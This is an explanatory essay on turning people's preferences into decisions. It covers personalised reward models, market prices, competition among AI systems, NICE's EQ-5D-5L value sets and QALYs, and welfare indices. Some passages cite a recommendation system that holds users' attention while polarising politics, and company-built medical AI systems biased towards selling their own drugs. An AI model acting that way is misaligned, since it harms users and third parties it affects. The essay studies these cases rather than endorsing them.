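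Eldagla and colleagues used two public data sets that record who made each judgement. For PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote their own prompts in 2023, often on values or controversial subjects, and rated responses from 21 language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of 15 pairs of responses each, and 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each.

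On Community Alignment, an existing reward model predicted 64.0 per cent of the choices that Eldagla and colleagues held back for testing. Their own model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate. The whole gain came from the shared weights, since setting the personal adjustments to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On PRISM, the shared weights raised accuracy from 59.0 to 63.3 per cent, but weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to somebody else.

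They tried several ways to find a personal effect. Removing the model's usual penalty on large adjustments produced no gain, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. They then fitted the model to 140 people and adjusted it to 60 new ones, using between 5 and 50 pairs from each. The adjusted model never did better than the shared weights alone, and with five pairs it was less accurate on the new people, at 65.4 per cent compared with 66.6 per cent.

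LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than the existing reward model. It fitted 99.5 per cent of its training pairs but predicted only 61 per cent of the test pairs, so it had mostly memorised the training data. Eldagla and colleagues also found a fault in LoRe's published code. The code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text but left brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so the model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98 to 59 per cent, and LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the fault had affected LoRe's published figures.

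A method that finds no personal differences may be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with planted differences. They simulated 60 people with different tastes who judged the same responses. One shared set of weights predicted only 52 per cent of their choices, while weights fitted to each simulated person predicted 91 per cent. They then altered the PRISM embeddings to create two camps with opposite tastes, keeping about 15 pairs per person. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent when the planted difference was half the size of a typical difference between two responses. The method can therefore detect a deep division even with little data per person, though it could still miss a faint one. Even among the simulated people, it matched only about half to their own tastes.

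### Agreement, poor questions or too little data

Perhaps most people simply want the same things from a chatbot. The shared weights worked as well for the 60 newcomers as for the people who supplied the data. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted each separately, the weights from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own did. The shared taste leaned slightly towards responses that were confident, helpful and fluent, qualities that few people object to. (These leanings were weak, and measuring them depended partly on which AI model had written the example texts.)

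A survey by Zhang and colleagues makes general agreement seem unlikely. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries and asked each to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. For most prompts, the researchers had selected responses that differed in values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. People in every country varied widely in which values they preferred. By contrast, 21 language models answering in English gave mostly secular responses that stressed self-expression, and their range of values covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

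Zhang and colleagues argue that this similarity makes most feedback data unsuitable for studying disagreement. If all the responses are secular, nobody can show a preference for a religious one. Sets of four responses sampled from the same model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing different values, that figure rose to 60 per cent.

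Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on PRISM by replacing the human ratings with those of an AI judge that always favoured one kind of value. Standard training on PRISM's original responses barely moved a language model towards that value. When they kept the same prompts and judge but used more varied responses, the retrained models beat the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Since the judge's preference was the same in both cases, the original responses must have hidden it.

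This could well explain the null result on PRISM. The planted camps are consistent with this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues added the missing variation directly to the embeddings. But the explanation doesn't apply as easily to Community Alignment, where Zhang and colleagues had a model write three deliberately varied responses for the first turn of every conversation. If personal differences exist in that dataset, something else must be obscuring them.

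The embeddings may partly explain this result. They came from a model trained to score quality, and when Eldagla and colleagues measured 11 qualities in them, "safety" and "values" pointed in almost the same direction. A model that takes embeddings as input cannot learn people's preferences about a quality that the embeddings barely record. The sample was also small and all in English, so it may have contained less disagreement than the full data set.

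Too little data per person is a plausible explanation for the PRISM result, at least for mild differences. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, where even the 37 heaviest contributors showed no personal effect, although that is too few people to rule out a small one.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, looked for an effect of personalisation in live conversations. They invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four versions of a Llama language model without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model. The second had extra training on everybody's PRISM ratings. The third had that training too, plus settings for each person that combined shared components in different proportions. The fourth was given a written description of the person.

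| Version | Favourite first response | Rating compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal settings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings over the ordinary model. Personal settings added about 1.5 points more. That gain was statistically significant, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a full conversation. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain from personal settings, since 92 per cent of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about their wishes for AI still described them.

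The extra training also made responses longer, and people tended to choose longer first responses, so part of the shared gain may reflect length. The two trained versions differed in training method as well as personal settings. Giving some participants another person's settings would have been a cleaner test, like the one Eldagla and colleagues ran on their data.

People's answers in PRISM-X were also inconsistent. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite only 69 per cent of the time. Some of the choices that Eldagla and colleagues' model failed to predict may therefore be unpredictable, even from an exact description of each person's tastes.

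The small gain from personalisation in PRISM-X and the wide differences in the YouGov survey make it unlikely that people simply agree. More probably, they share a view of what makes a response good, and the available data capture that view much better than they capture conflicts over values. A developer could use one set of shared weights to choose between a clear answer and a muddled one, but the null result does not justify using them to choose between religious and secular comfort.

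Community Alignment could support a more direct test, because at least ten annotators judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts. Researchers can see how those annotators divided without using embeddings or fitting factors. Repeating some questions, as in Aiyer and Shao's method, would help distinguish firm disagreement between annotators from wavering by individual annotators.

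## What do market prices reveal about what people want?

Market prices depend on what people buy, sell and go without. Surveys and pairwise comparisons require people to answer questions, which they often do inconsistently or not at all.

### Hayek's argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), written during a long dispute over central planning. He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just fallen vacant. A planning board can't collect such facts in time to use them. If it relies on statistics instead, it has to lump together goods that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision.

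If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes more expensive. Manufacturers use less of it without knowing which happened, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hayek compared these manufacturers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He admitted that their adjustments are never perfect, but thought it remarkable that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

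A price is a useful signal for making decisions but a poor one for working out what each person prefers. A can maker would respond to a higher tin price in the same way whether demand had risen or supply had fallen. But a government deciding whether to support tin miners would need to know which had happened, and it couldn't tell from the price alone.

### Two people and one price

Ann has 10 loaves of bread and 2 litres of milk. Ben has 4 loaves and 12 litres. Ann likes to hold half of her wealth in bread and half in milk, while Ben likes a quarter in bread and the rest in milk. Economists call these tastes Cobb–Douglas preferences. An auctioneer calls out the price of a loaf in litres of milk, and Ann and Ben each reply with the number of loaves they would buy or sell at that price.

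| Price of a loaf | Loaves Ann would sell | Loaves Ben would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 4 | 0 |
| ½ litre | 3 | 3 |
| ¼ litre | 1 | 9 |

At one litre a loaf, Ann's goods are worth 12 litres. She wants 6 litres' worth of bread, which is 6 loaves, and offers the other 4 for sale. Ben's goods are worth 16 litres, so he wants 4 loaves and already has them. The auctioneer therefore lowers the price to half a litre. Ann's goods are then worth 7 litres and Ben's 14, and each wants 7 loaves. Ann sells Ben 3 loaves for 1.5 litres of milk.

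The outcome is *Pareto optimal*, which means nobody can gain from a further change unless somebody else loses. Both people now value a little more bread at half a litre a loaf, so another trade couldn't benefit them both.

The final trade reveals little about Ann. Someone with 6 loaves and 3 litres who wanted only a quarter of their wealth in bread would also sell three loaves at that price. The trade also doesn't show whether Ann or Ben is hungry.

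### The shortest possible message

A full description of Ann and Ben takes six numbers: two holdings and one taste for each person. The final trade takes two, a price and a number of loaves. Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, found that, roughly speaking, no other procedure can work with a smaller message.

Their result covers economies in which a fixed number of people exchange goods but produce nothing. The procedure must always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, and it must preserve privacy, so that each person accepts or rejects a proposed message knowing only their own tastes and holdings. The message must also change without sudden jumps as people's circumstances change. Without a condition like this, a code could pack any amount of data into a single number, for instance by alternating the digits of two other numbers. The result also depends on how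 one measures the size of a message. Walker showed in *On the informational size of message spaces* that it holds under some reasonable definitions and fails under others.

Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that only the competitive market achieves this minimum if the procedure must also leave everyone at least as well off as they started. The proof also requires somewhat stricter continuity conditions. If the procedure may leave some people worse off, the market is not the only one that achieves the minimum. For example, another procedure treats everyone's taste for bread as twice as strong as it is, then runs an ordinary market. The outcome is still Pareto optimal because the distortion is the same for everyone, but some people may end up worse off than they started.

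For K people and L goods, the market's message contains K(L − 1) numbers. With 1,000 people and 100 goods, that is 99,000 numbers, of which only 99 are prices and the rest describe who trades what. Hayek admired the fact that each person needs to know only the 99 prices and their own trades.

These theorems count only the numbers needed to confirm that an outcome is efficient, not the auctioneer's earlier calls. They also require only efficiency, and an economy usually has many Pareto-optimal outcomes, some of them very unequal. Jordan considers a procedure that picks the one with the highest total welfare, by a particular measure, while still leaving nobody worse off. It needs KL numbers, which for Ann and Ben means four instead of two. The market's message is shorter partly because the market doesn't select among efficient outcomes by total welfare.

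### Goods that only work together

Many goods can't be divided as finely as bread and milk. Suppose Ann would pay €30 for two adjoining market stalls and nothing for one alone, while Ben would pay €20 for either stall and no more for both. The stalls are worth most if Ann gets both. Each must cost at least €20 to keep Ben from buying one, but then the pair costs at least €40 and Ann won't buy it, so no price per stall gives the best result. A separate price for the pair would, such as €25 for both and €21 for one.

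The number of such prices grows very quickly with the number of items. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure guaranteed to find the most valuable allocation must reveal prices that support it. If people's values for combinations can take any form, L items may require a price for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles. For 30 items that is more than a billion prices, as much information as a full description of one bidder's preferences. The result holds even if everybody answers honestly, so better incentives would not reduce the number of prices required.

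Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always secures at least half of the greatest possible value. Nisan and Segal show that any procedure that guarantees more than half must sometimes transmit at least 155 million bits when there are 30 items.

Simple prices do work in some cases. If the items are substitutes, so that a rise in the price of one never makes people want less of another, one price per item is enough. If the items are identical, a good approximation takes very few bits. These exceptions matter because real preferences are rarely as complex as the worst case. But a planner has to know that a population's preferences have the right form before relying on a short list of prices, and preferences for public projects often don't. For example, a swimming pool and the bus route that serves it may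 each be worth little without the other.

### Whose wants a price counts

Prices depend on how much people are willing to pay, which depends on how much they have. Suppose a firm can develop a medicine for only one of two equally bad diseases, and every patient would give up 5 per cent of a year's income for a cure.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 300 |
| Income of each | €80,000 | €20,000 |
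| Each would pay | €4,000 | €1,000 |
| Possible revenue | €400,000 | €300,000 |

If the two medicines cost the same to develop, the firm earns more by curing disease A, although a cure for B would do three times as much good. In effect, the firm maximises a weighted sum of benefits, like Harsanyi's, with weights proportional to income. Dividing each payment by the patient's income would rank the cures correctly, but only because the example assumes that 5 per cent of income means the same to everyone. That assumption is a comparison between people, which we can't derive from the price.

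Economists often reply that governments should redistribute money and leave prices alone. Under standard assumptions, a market can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome if people start with the right holdings. This is a good reason not to fix the price of bread to help the poor. But a government still has to decide how much to transfer and to whom, and prices don't give it the information about people's needs that it would use to decide.

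Prices also leave out effects on people outside the trade. If a late-night delivery is worth €12 to a customer and costs €9 to provide, the two sides can agree on a price in between. But if the van's noise costs the neighbours €5 in lost sleep, the delivery does €2 more harm than good. Economists call such harm to outsiders an *external effect*. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply the idea to AI systems. A system is *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a social network's recommendation system is directly aligned because it holds users' attention, as the operator wants, but not socially aligned because it also makes politics more polarised.

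Public goods cause the opposite problem, since a market may not provide them even when everybody wants them. Suppose street lighting costs €20,000 and is worth €30 to each of a town's 1,000 residents. Together they value it at €30,000, but no resident would pay for it alone, and each would do best if the others paid. Someone who looked only at sales would conclude that nobody wanted street lighting. In principle the town could charge each resident a price that matched their benefit, but residents who knew this would have a reason to understate that benefit.

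### Market demand and the representative consumer

Economists often describe a whole market as if one *representative consumer* did all the buying. When this description works, sales figures reveal something like a collective preference, at least among people with money. But it doesn't always work, and a small example shows why.

Cara owns 60 loaves and always wants two loaves for each litre of milk. Dan owns 60 litres and always wants two litres for each loaf.

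| Price of a loaf | Cara wants | Dan wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 40 loaves, 20 litres | 20 loaves, 40 litres | 60 loaves, 60 litres |
| 2 litres | 48 loaves, 24 litres | 15 loaves, 30 litres | 63 loaves, 54 litres |

Suppose the price of bread doubles and market demand for it rises. This happens because Cara owns the bread, so the higher price makes her richer, and she spends most of her gain on bread.

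Cara and Dan each choose consistently, but no single person with consistent preferences would choose their combined totals. At the lower price, they buy 60 loaves and 60 litres, although 63 loaves and 54 litres would cost only 117 litres of their combined budget of 120. At the higher price, they buy 63 loaves and 54 litres, although they could still afford 60 of each. A single person who made these choices would be preferring each bundle to the other.

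In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how widely such behaviour can arise. Some population of consistent consumers could produce almost any pattern of market demand, provided that demand changes smoothly with relative prices, people spend exactly what they earn from selling, there are at least as many people as goods, and no price comes too close to zero. The assumption that each person is rational therefore places very few restrictions on how the whole market behaves.

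Alan Kirman pointed out in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that even when one imaginary "representative" consumer fits a market's total demand, that consumer may prefer one policy while every real person prefers another. An official who judged policies by their effect on the representative consumer could then choose the policy that every real person likes less.

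Terence Gorman had worked out in 1953 when total demand depends only on total income and not on who has it. Each person's demand for each good must take the form

demand = aᵢ(prices) + b(prices) × incomeᵢ

The first part may differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone, so rich and poor must spend an extra euro in the same way. If everybody spends 20 cents of each extra euro on bread, moving €100 from Ann to Ben leaves bread sales unchanged. Cara and Dan don't meet this condition, because at equal prices Cara spends two-thirds of any extra income on bread and Dan one-third.

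Actual households also fail to meet the condition, because poorer households spend a larger share of any extra money on food than richer ones do. The condition may be close enough to true for a narrow range of incomes or a minor good. Even where it holds exactly, a gain to the representative consumer shows only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they will.

### Competition between AI systems

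Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a different use of competition in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask whether a user can be well served by AI companies whose goals each differ slightly from the user's. Their example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems made by drug companies, each of which wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug.

Suppose half of all patients do better on drug A and half on drug B, and the doctor can't tell which drug is better for which patient. The scores below show how much each company likes each result.

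| Patient | Drug given | Benefit to patient | Company A's score | Company B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does better on A | A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Does better on A | B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Does better on B | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Does better on B | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each company would rather sell its own drug to every patient. But the average of the two scores equals the patient's benefit in every row, because the companies' biases cancel out.

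The *market-alignment condition* generalises this. It requires weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the world

| w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u | ≤ ε

Here u is the user's utility, each U is one company's utility, and ε is the allowed error. Some blend of the companies' utilities must be close to the user's, but no single company's has to be.

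Suppose both companies offer a system that always recommends drug A, which gives patients an average benefit of 0.5. An honest system would give 0.6. If company B offered one, the doctor would switch to it and company B's average score would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, so the original situation can't last. The general proof applies the same reasoning to every company. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching to the system that is best for the user, so their blended score can't rise either. That blend is within ε of the user's own utility, so a user who tries all the systems and picks the best one gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would provide.

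Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults every system, provided that a perfectly aligned system could teach the user which action is best. A third result covers users who choose less precisely but report their beliefs honestly. It adds more error terms to the bound and requires an assumption about how the user's information overlaps with the systems' information.

The condition is most plausible when companies' biases are directly opposed, as they are here. It fails if they share a bias. If all the companies profit when doctors prescribe a drug instead of exercise, every blend of their scores also favours drugs, and competition won't remove the bias.

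Another argument for the condition is that developers may all aim at what the user wants but err in different directions, so their errors average out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many systems would be enough if the errors were independent. For ten actions, ten states, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives 415 systems. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, but only a handful of companies make leading models.

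The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had been guessing at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. These were factual errors, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also reports that models give similar answers to open-ended questions, and Zhang and colleagues found similar values across the models they tested. If every available model favours secular comfort over religious comfort, blending them will not reverse that preference.

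Collina and colleagues tested the condition more directly. They had an AI model stand in for a person and judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created imperfect copies of it by rephrasing its instructions in 100 ways. The best blend of the copies had about 52 per cent less error than the best single copy. For average human film ratings, the reduction was over 70 per cent, although an unweighted average of the copies did worse than the best single copy. Blends of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one model did.

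The tests are good evidence that a blend of models can be closer to a person than any single model. They are weaker evidence for the condition, because they measured average error and the condition limits the error for every action and state. The opinions a model expresses may also differ from the aims of the company that sells it. In small simulated markets where the companies' aims were known, users always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second company usually helped a good deal.

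With many users, the result depends on whether companies can offer each user a different system. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, prove that if they can, every user can do about as well as with an aligned system that has only the information all the companies have. The proof assumes that each company's interests divide into a separate part for each user, and that some combination of the companies' parts for a given user matches that user's utility. If each company must offer everyone the same system, the market can settle on systems that give users almost no useful information. A company may withhold information that would help everybody because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

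Personalised competition thus does not need a single summary of everyone's preferences, because each user's choice of system affects only the service that user receives. The model also assumes that users can judge which system is best for them, which is hard for a doctor who needs the system because she can't judge the drugs herself. Each user's utility in the model depends only on that user's own action, so effects on other people are left out. For example, a system that helps a delivery firm plan its night routes could meet every condition even if the deliveries keep the neighbours awake.

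## How do governments turn public preferences into a single number?

Patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) don't pay a market price for most treatments, so we can't use sales to measure how much they want them. The NHS can't afford every drug. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has to judge whether treating migraines is better value than giving people with cancer a few more months of life. It compares them using a number based on interviews with the public.

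The number starts with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. Patients describe their health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sets of answers. Researchers write each set as a five-digit code, such as 11111 for no problems or 11122 for slight pain and slight anxiety. A *value set* then gives every code a score on a scale where 0 is dead and 1 is perfect health, as NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains.

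### Trading years of life for health

The scores come from a task called the *time trade-off*, which Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, describe step by step. The interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a certain state of health and then dying. How many years in full health would be just as good? The interviewer varies the number until the person finds the two lives about the same. If t is that number of years,

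value = t / 10

so someone who would accept seven healthy years gives the state a value of 0.7.

Some states seem worse than dying at once. For these, the interviewer puts ten years of full health before the ten bad years, and again asks how many healthy years would be as good as the whole life. The formula becomes

value = (t − 10) / 10

and an answer of five years gives −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, from someone who would rather die now than live through all twenty years.

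The scale makes people's answers comparable by counting a healthy year as 1 for everybody. But a mother of young children may refuse to give up even a month of life to avoid severe pain. Her answer is scored as if she hardly minds pain, when she may simply want very much to stay alive.

### From 102 health states to 3,125

Nobody could value all 3,125 states in one interview, so for the current British value set, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) asked 1,200 adults about 102 of them. Each person valued ten states, mostly by video call, between January and September 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), a summary of the study. This produced about 12,000 answers, or nearly 120 per state. The researchers then excluded any answer that the participant wanted to reconsider on review. This probably removed many mistakes, but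 it may also have removed the views of people who found a choice hard.

A regression fills in the other 3,023 states. It estimates 20 coefficients, one for each level of each dimension below "no problems", and a state's score is

1 − mobility − self-care − usual activities − pain − anxiety

where each term is the deduction for the level reported. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, give a score of 0.959 for slight anxiety alone and 0.903 for slight anxiety with slight pain. Slight anxiety therefore costs 0.041 and slight pain 0.056:

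score of 11122 = 1 − 0.056 − 0.041 = 0.903

In the terms of the interview, the model's average person would give up almost one year in ten to be rid of both.

The formula assumes that slight pain takes 0.056 off the score whether someone is otherwise healthy or can't get out of bed. An older British value set, for a version of the questionnaire with three levels per dimension, made one exception by taking a further 0.269 off any state with an extreme problem. Moderate pain alone therefore scored 0.796, and extreme pain alone scored 0.264.

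How much such assumptions matter depends on which health states people are in. Among the 7,776 Scottish adults in Cheng and Li's survey, only 594 of the 3,125 possible states occurred. After weighting, about 48 per cent of people were in full health or had only slight pain, slight anxiety or both. A mistake about severe states would affect few people in the survey, but many of the patients whose treatments NICE has to judge.

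### Comparing two drugs

Multiplying a health state's score by the number of years someone spends in it gives *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). Ten years at a score of 0.9 equal nine QALYs, the same as nine years in full health. NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings.

Suppose two drugs each cost £21,000 per patient, and both are for people with slight pain and slight anxiety. The first relieves the pain for ten years. The second extends life by one year. The table shows both drugs' scores under the current UK value set and an earlier one for England, without the discount NICE applies to later years.

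| | QALYs gained, UK set | Cost per QALY | QALYs gained, English set | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain drug | 0.56 | £37,500 | 0.63 | £33,300 |
| Life-extending drug | 0.90 | £23,300 | 0.86 | £24,400 |

NICE's standard threshold rose in April 2026 to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, according to its *Annual report and accounts 25 to 26* (2026). The pain drug's cost per QALY would fall within that range under the English set and above it under the UK set, even though its price and effect on patients are the same.

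Different people are responsible for the threshold and the value set. Before both changed, NICE (2025) described ministers as responsible for the medicines budget and NICE as responsible for its own methods. The public's stated preferences affect only how NICE measures benefit, and don't indicate how much the NHS should pay for it.

### Disputes over the value sets

Devlin and colleagues built the English set from interviews with 996 people, who also made pairwise comparisons between health states. Only 5.1 per cent of states in the English set were rated worse than dead, compared with more than a third in the three-level set, which was based on interviews from the early 1990s. The worst state scored −0.285 instead of −0.594, so treatments for very poor health would have brought smaller measured gains.

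NICE never adopted the English set. Government-commissioned reviewers raised concerns about how the researchers had conducted some interviews and treated logically inconsistent answers, such as a higher value for a plainly worse state. Cheng, Li and Thakumar note in *EQ-5D population norms for England* (2026) that these findings remain contested and that researchers still use the set widely. NICE asked for a new study with stricter checks and, in the meantime, had companies convert five-level answers to the old three-level scores. On 27 August 2026 it switched to Rowen and colleagues' set, in which the worst state scores −0.567.

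Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 adults in England with both five-level value sets. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the UK set and 0.885 with the English one, but among people who called their own health very bad, they were 0.243 and 0.313. Comparing only the national averages would miss this difference.

The change from the three-level set matters more for NICE's decisions. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) reran the economic models behind 39 past decisions with the new scores.

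| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other, extends life | 11 | Rose in 7, fell in 4 | Fell in 7, rose in 4 |
| Other, does not extend life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

The new set raises nearly all scores, especially low ones. Suppose the score for untreated patients with a skin disease rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and the score for treated patients rises from 0.80 to 0.84. The yearly benefit of treatment then falls from 0.30 to 0.19, but the value of an extra year of life with the untreated disease rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis were among those that looked like worse value for money under the new set.

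NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* says that people have become less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but that the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model have all changed too. The comparison by Biz and colleagues can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that the British now care more about living longer. They also found that the old and new sets rank some pairs of health states in opposite orders, so the sets disagree about more than how far apart the states are.

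NICE accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and plans to rely on its committees' existing flexibility. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that a drug industry study of 71 appraisals found the same pattern. The industry has an obvious interest in higher spending, but its findings agree with NICE's figures on the direction of the effect.

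### Minorities, patients and adaptation

Suppose 90 people in 100 would give up half a year out of ten years of life to avoid a certain level of anxiety, and the other ten would give up six years. The average is 1.05 years, which gives a score of 0.895. That is too low for the 90, whose own answers give 0.95, and much too high for the ten, whose answers give 0.4.

One defence of using the average is that NICE approves a drug for a whole group of patients, so it needs their total benefit, which the average gives correctly if patients' preferences resemble the public's. Patients who care little about their symptoms can also decline the drug. But those who care a great deal can't get a rejected drug on the NHS, so they bear most of the harm when the average undervalues it. In *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, Schneider (2024) used an online method to build a separate value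 set for each of 874 people. NICE could use sets like these to check how many people's own scores would reverse a decision, though Schneider's sample was not representative.

Another objection is that the value set relies on what the general public imagines, while people who live with a long-term condition often rate it better than outsiders expect. Devlin and colleagues give the usual reason for asking the public, which is that taxpayers and potential patients should decide how to spend public money.

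Using patients' values instead would not always help patients, because it can lower the measured benefit of curing a disability while raising the benefit of keeping disabled people alive. If the public scores a disability at 0.5 and people who have it score it at 0.8, a cure that lasts ten years is worth five QALYs by the public's score and only two by the patients'. Saving the life of someone who will live ten more years with the disability is worth five QALYs by the public's score and eight by the patients'.

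Whether the public's scores or patients' scores are right depends partly on why patients adapt. Some learn new skills and find life better than they feared. In that case the public is wrong about the facts, and interviewers could tell participants what patients report. Others may have lowered their expectations because they had no choice, so their answers understate the harm. Even accurate scores leave a moral problem, because saving a disabled person's life counts for fewer QALYs than saving a healthy person's. In the United States, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review also reports a measure that values everyone's added years of life equally.

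The time trade-off measures what people want for themselves, which may differ from how they want a health service to treat others. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the British health economics institute OHE, reports that many people asked about end-of-life care would put better quality of life ahead of longer life. The new value set tends to shift spending towards longer life. NICE already departs from a plain sum by multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. These multipliers serve the same purpose as the weights in Harsanyi's formula, and time trade-off answers can't supply them.

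### What GDP and the Human Development Index weight by

Health is one part of welfare, and governments also want a number for the whole. The most familiar is gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what a country produces in a year. Statisticians multiply the quantity of each good by its price and add up the results, so a loaf of bread counts for more than a litre of milk if it costs more. They value most public services at what they cost to provide and leave out unpaid care at home.

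Like prices, GDP growth gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose a country has two households, one earning €90,000 and the other €10,000. If the first household's income rises by 10 per cent and the second's falls by 20 per cent, total income grows by 7 per cent, but an index that gave each household's growth rate equal weight would fall by 5 per cent.

The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Index* (HDI) combines health, education and income. It places each on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the geometric mean:

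HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The health scale runs from a life expectancy of 20 years to one of 85. Education averages two measures of schooling, and income is measured on a logarithmic scale, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. The designers judged the three parts equally important, so they gave them equal weights without asking the public.

The HDI's equal weights can imply strange trade-offs. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an average income of $2,000, a rise in income of about $160 offsets the loss of a year of life expectancy. Where life expectancy is 80 and income is $60,000, offsetting the same loss takes about $6,900. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the index for putting such a low price on life in poor countries. A defender can answer that people with little money can also afford to pay less for longer life, but that argument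 brings back the income weighting the HDI was supposed to correct.

### Weights from stated choices

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot proposed taking the weights from people's own choices. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options. One option might offer slightly better health and the other slightly more freedom. If people tend to choose health, it gets the larger weight. A person's index then changes by

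weight₁ × change in rating₁ + weight₂ × change in rating₂ + …

Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did family, health, security, values and freedom. This counts against using either happiness or life satisfaction alone as the measure of welfare.

The method resembles health valuation, but ratings of freedom or security lack a unit like the years of life used in the time trade-off. Adding up different people's gains therefore still requires a separate assumption.

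Official statisticians have moved more cautiously. The new international standard for national accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, counts the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production in calculating *net* domestic product, but not GDP. In the Pact for the Future (2024), UN members asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed an expert group to recommend them. A set of indicators avoids fixed weights, but a minister choosing between health and income must still decide how much weight to give each.

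### Voting on a measure and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposes *futarchy*, a system that uses a measure of welfare to choose policies directly. People vote on what counts as welfare, usually through elected representatives, and betting markets determine which policies would increase it.

Suppose a town adopts a welfare index from 0 to 100 and is deciding whether to build a swimming pool. Traders can buy a contract that pays €1 for every point on the index in five years. Trades in one market count only if the town builds the pool, and trades in a second market count only if it doesn't. If the contract trades at €62 in the first market and €60 in the second, the town builds the pool and cancels every trade in the second. A trader who thinks the index would reach 65 with the pool has a reason to buy at €62, and buying moves the price towards that forecast.

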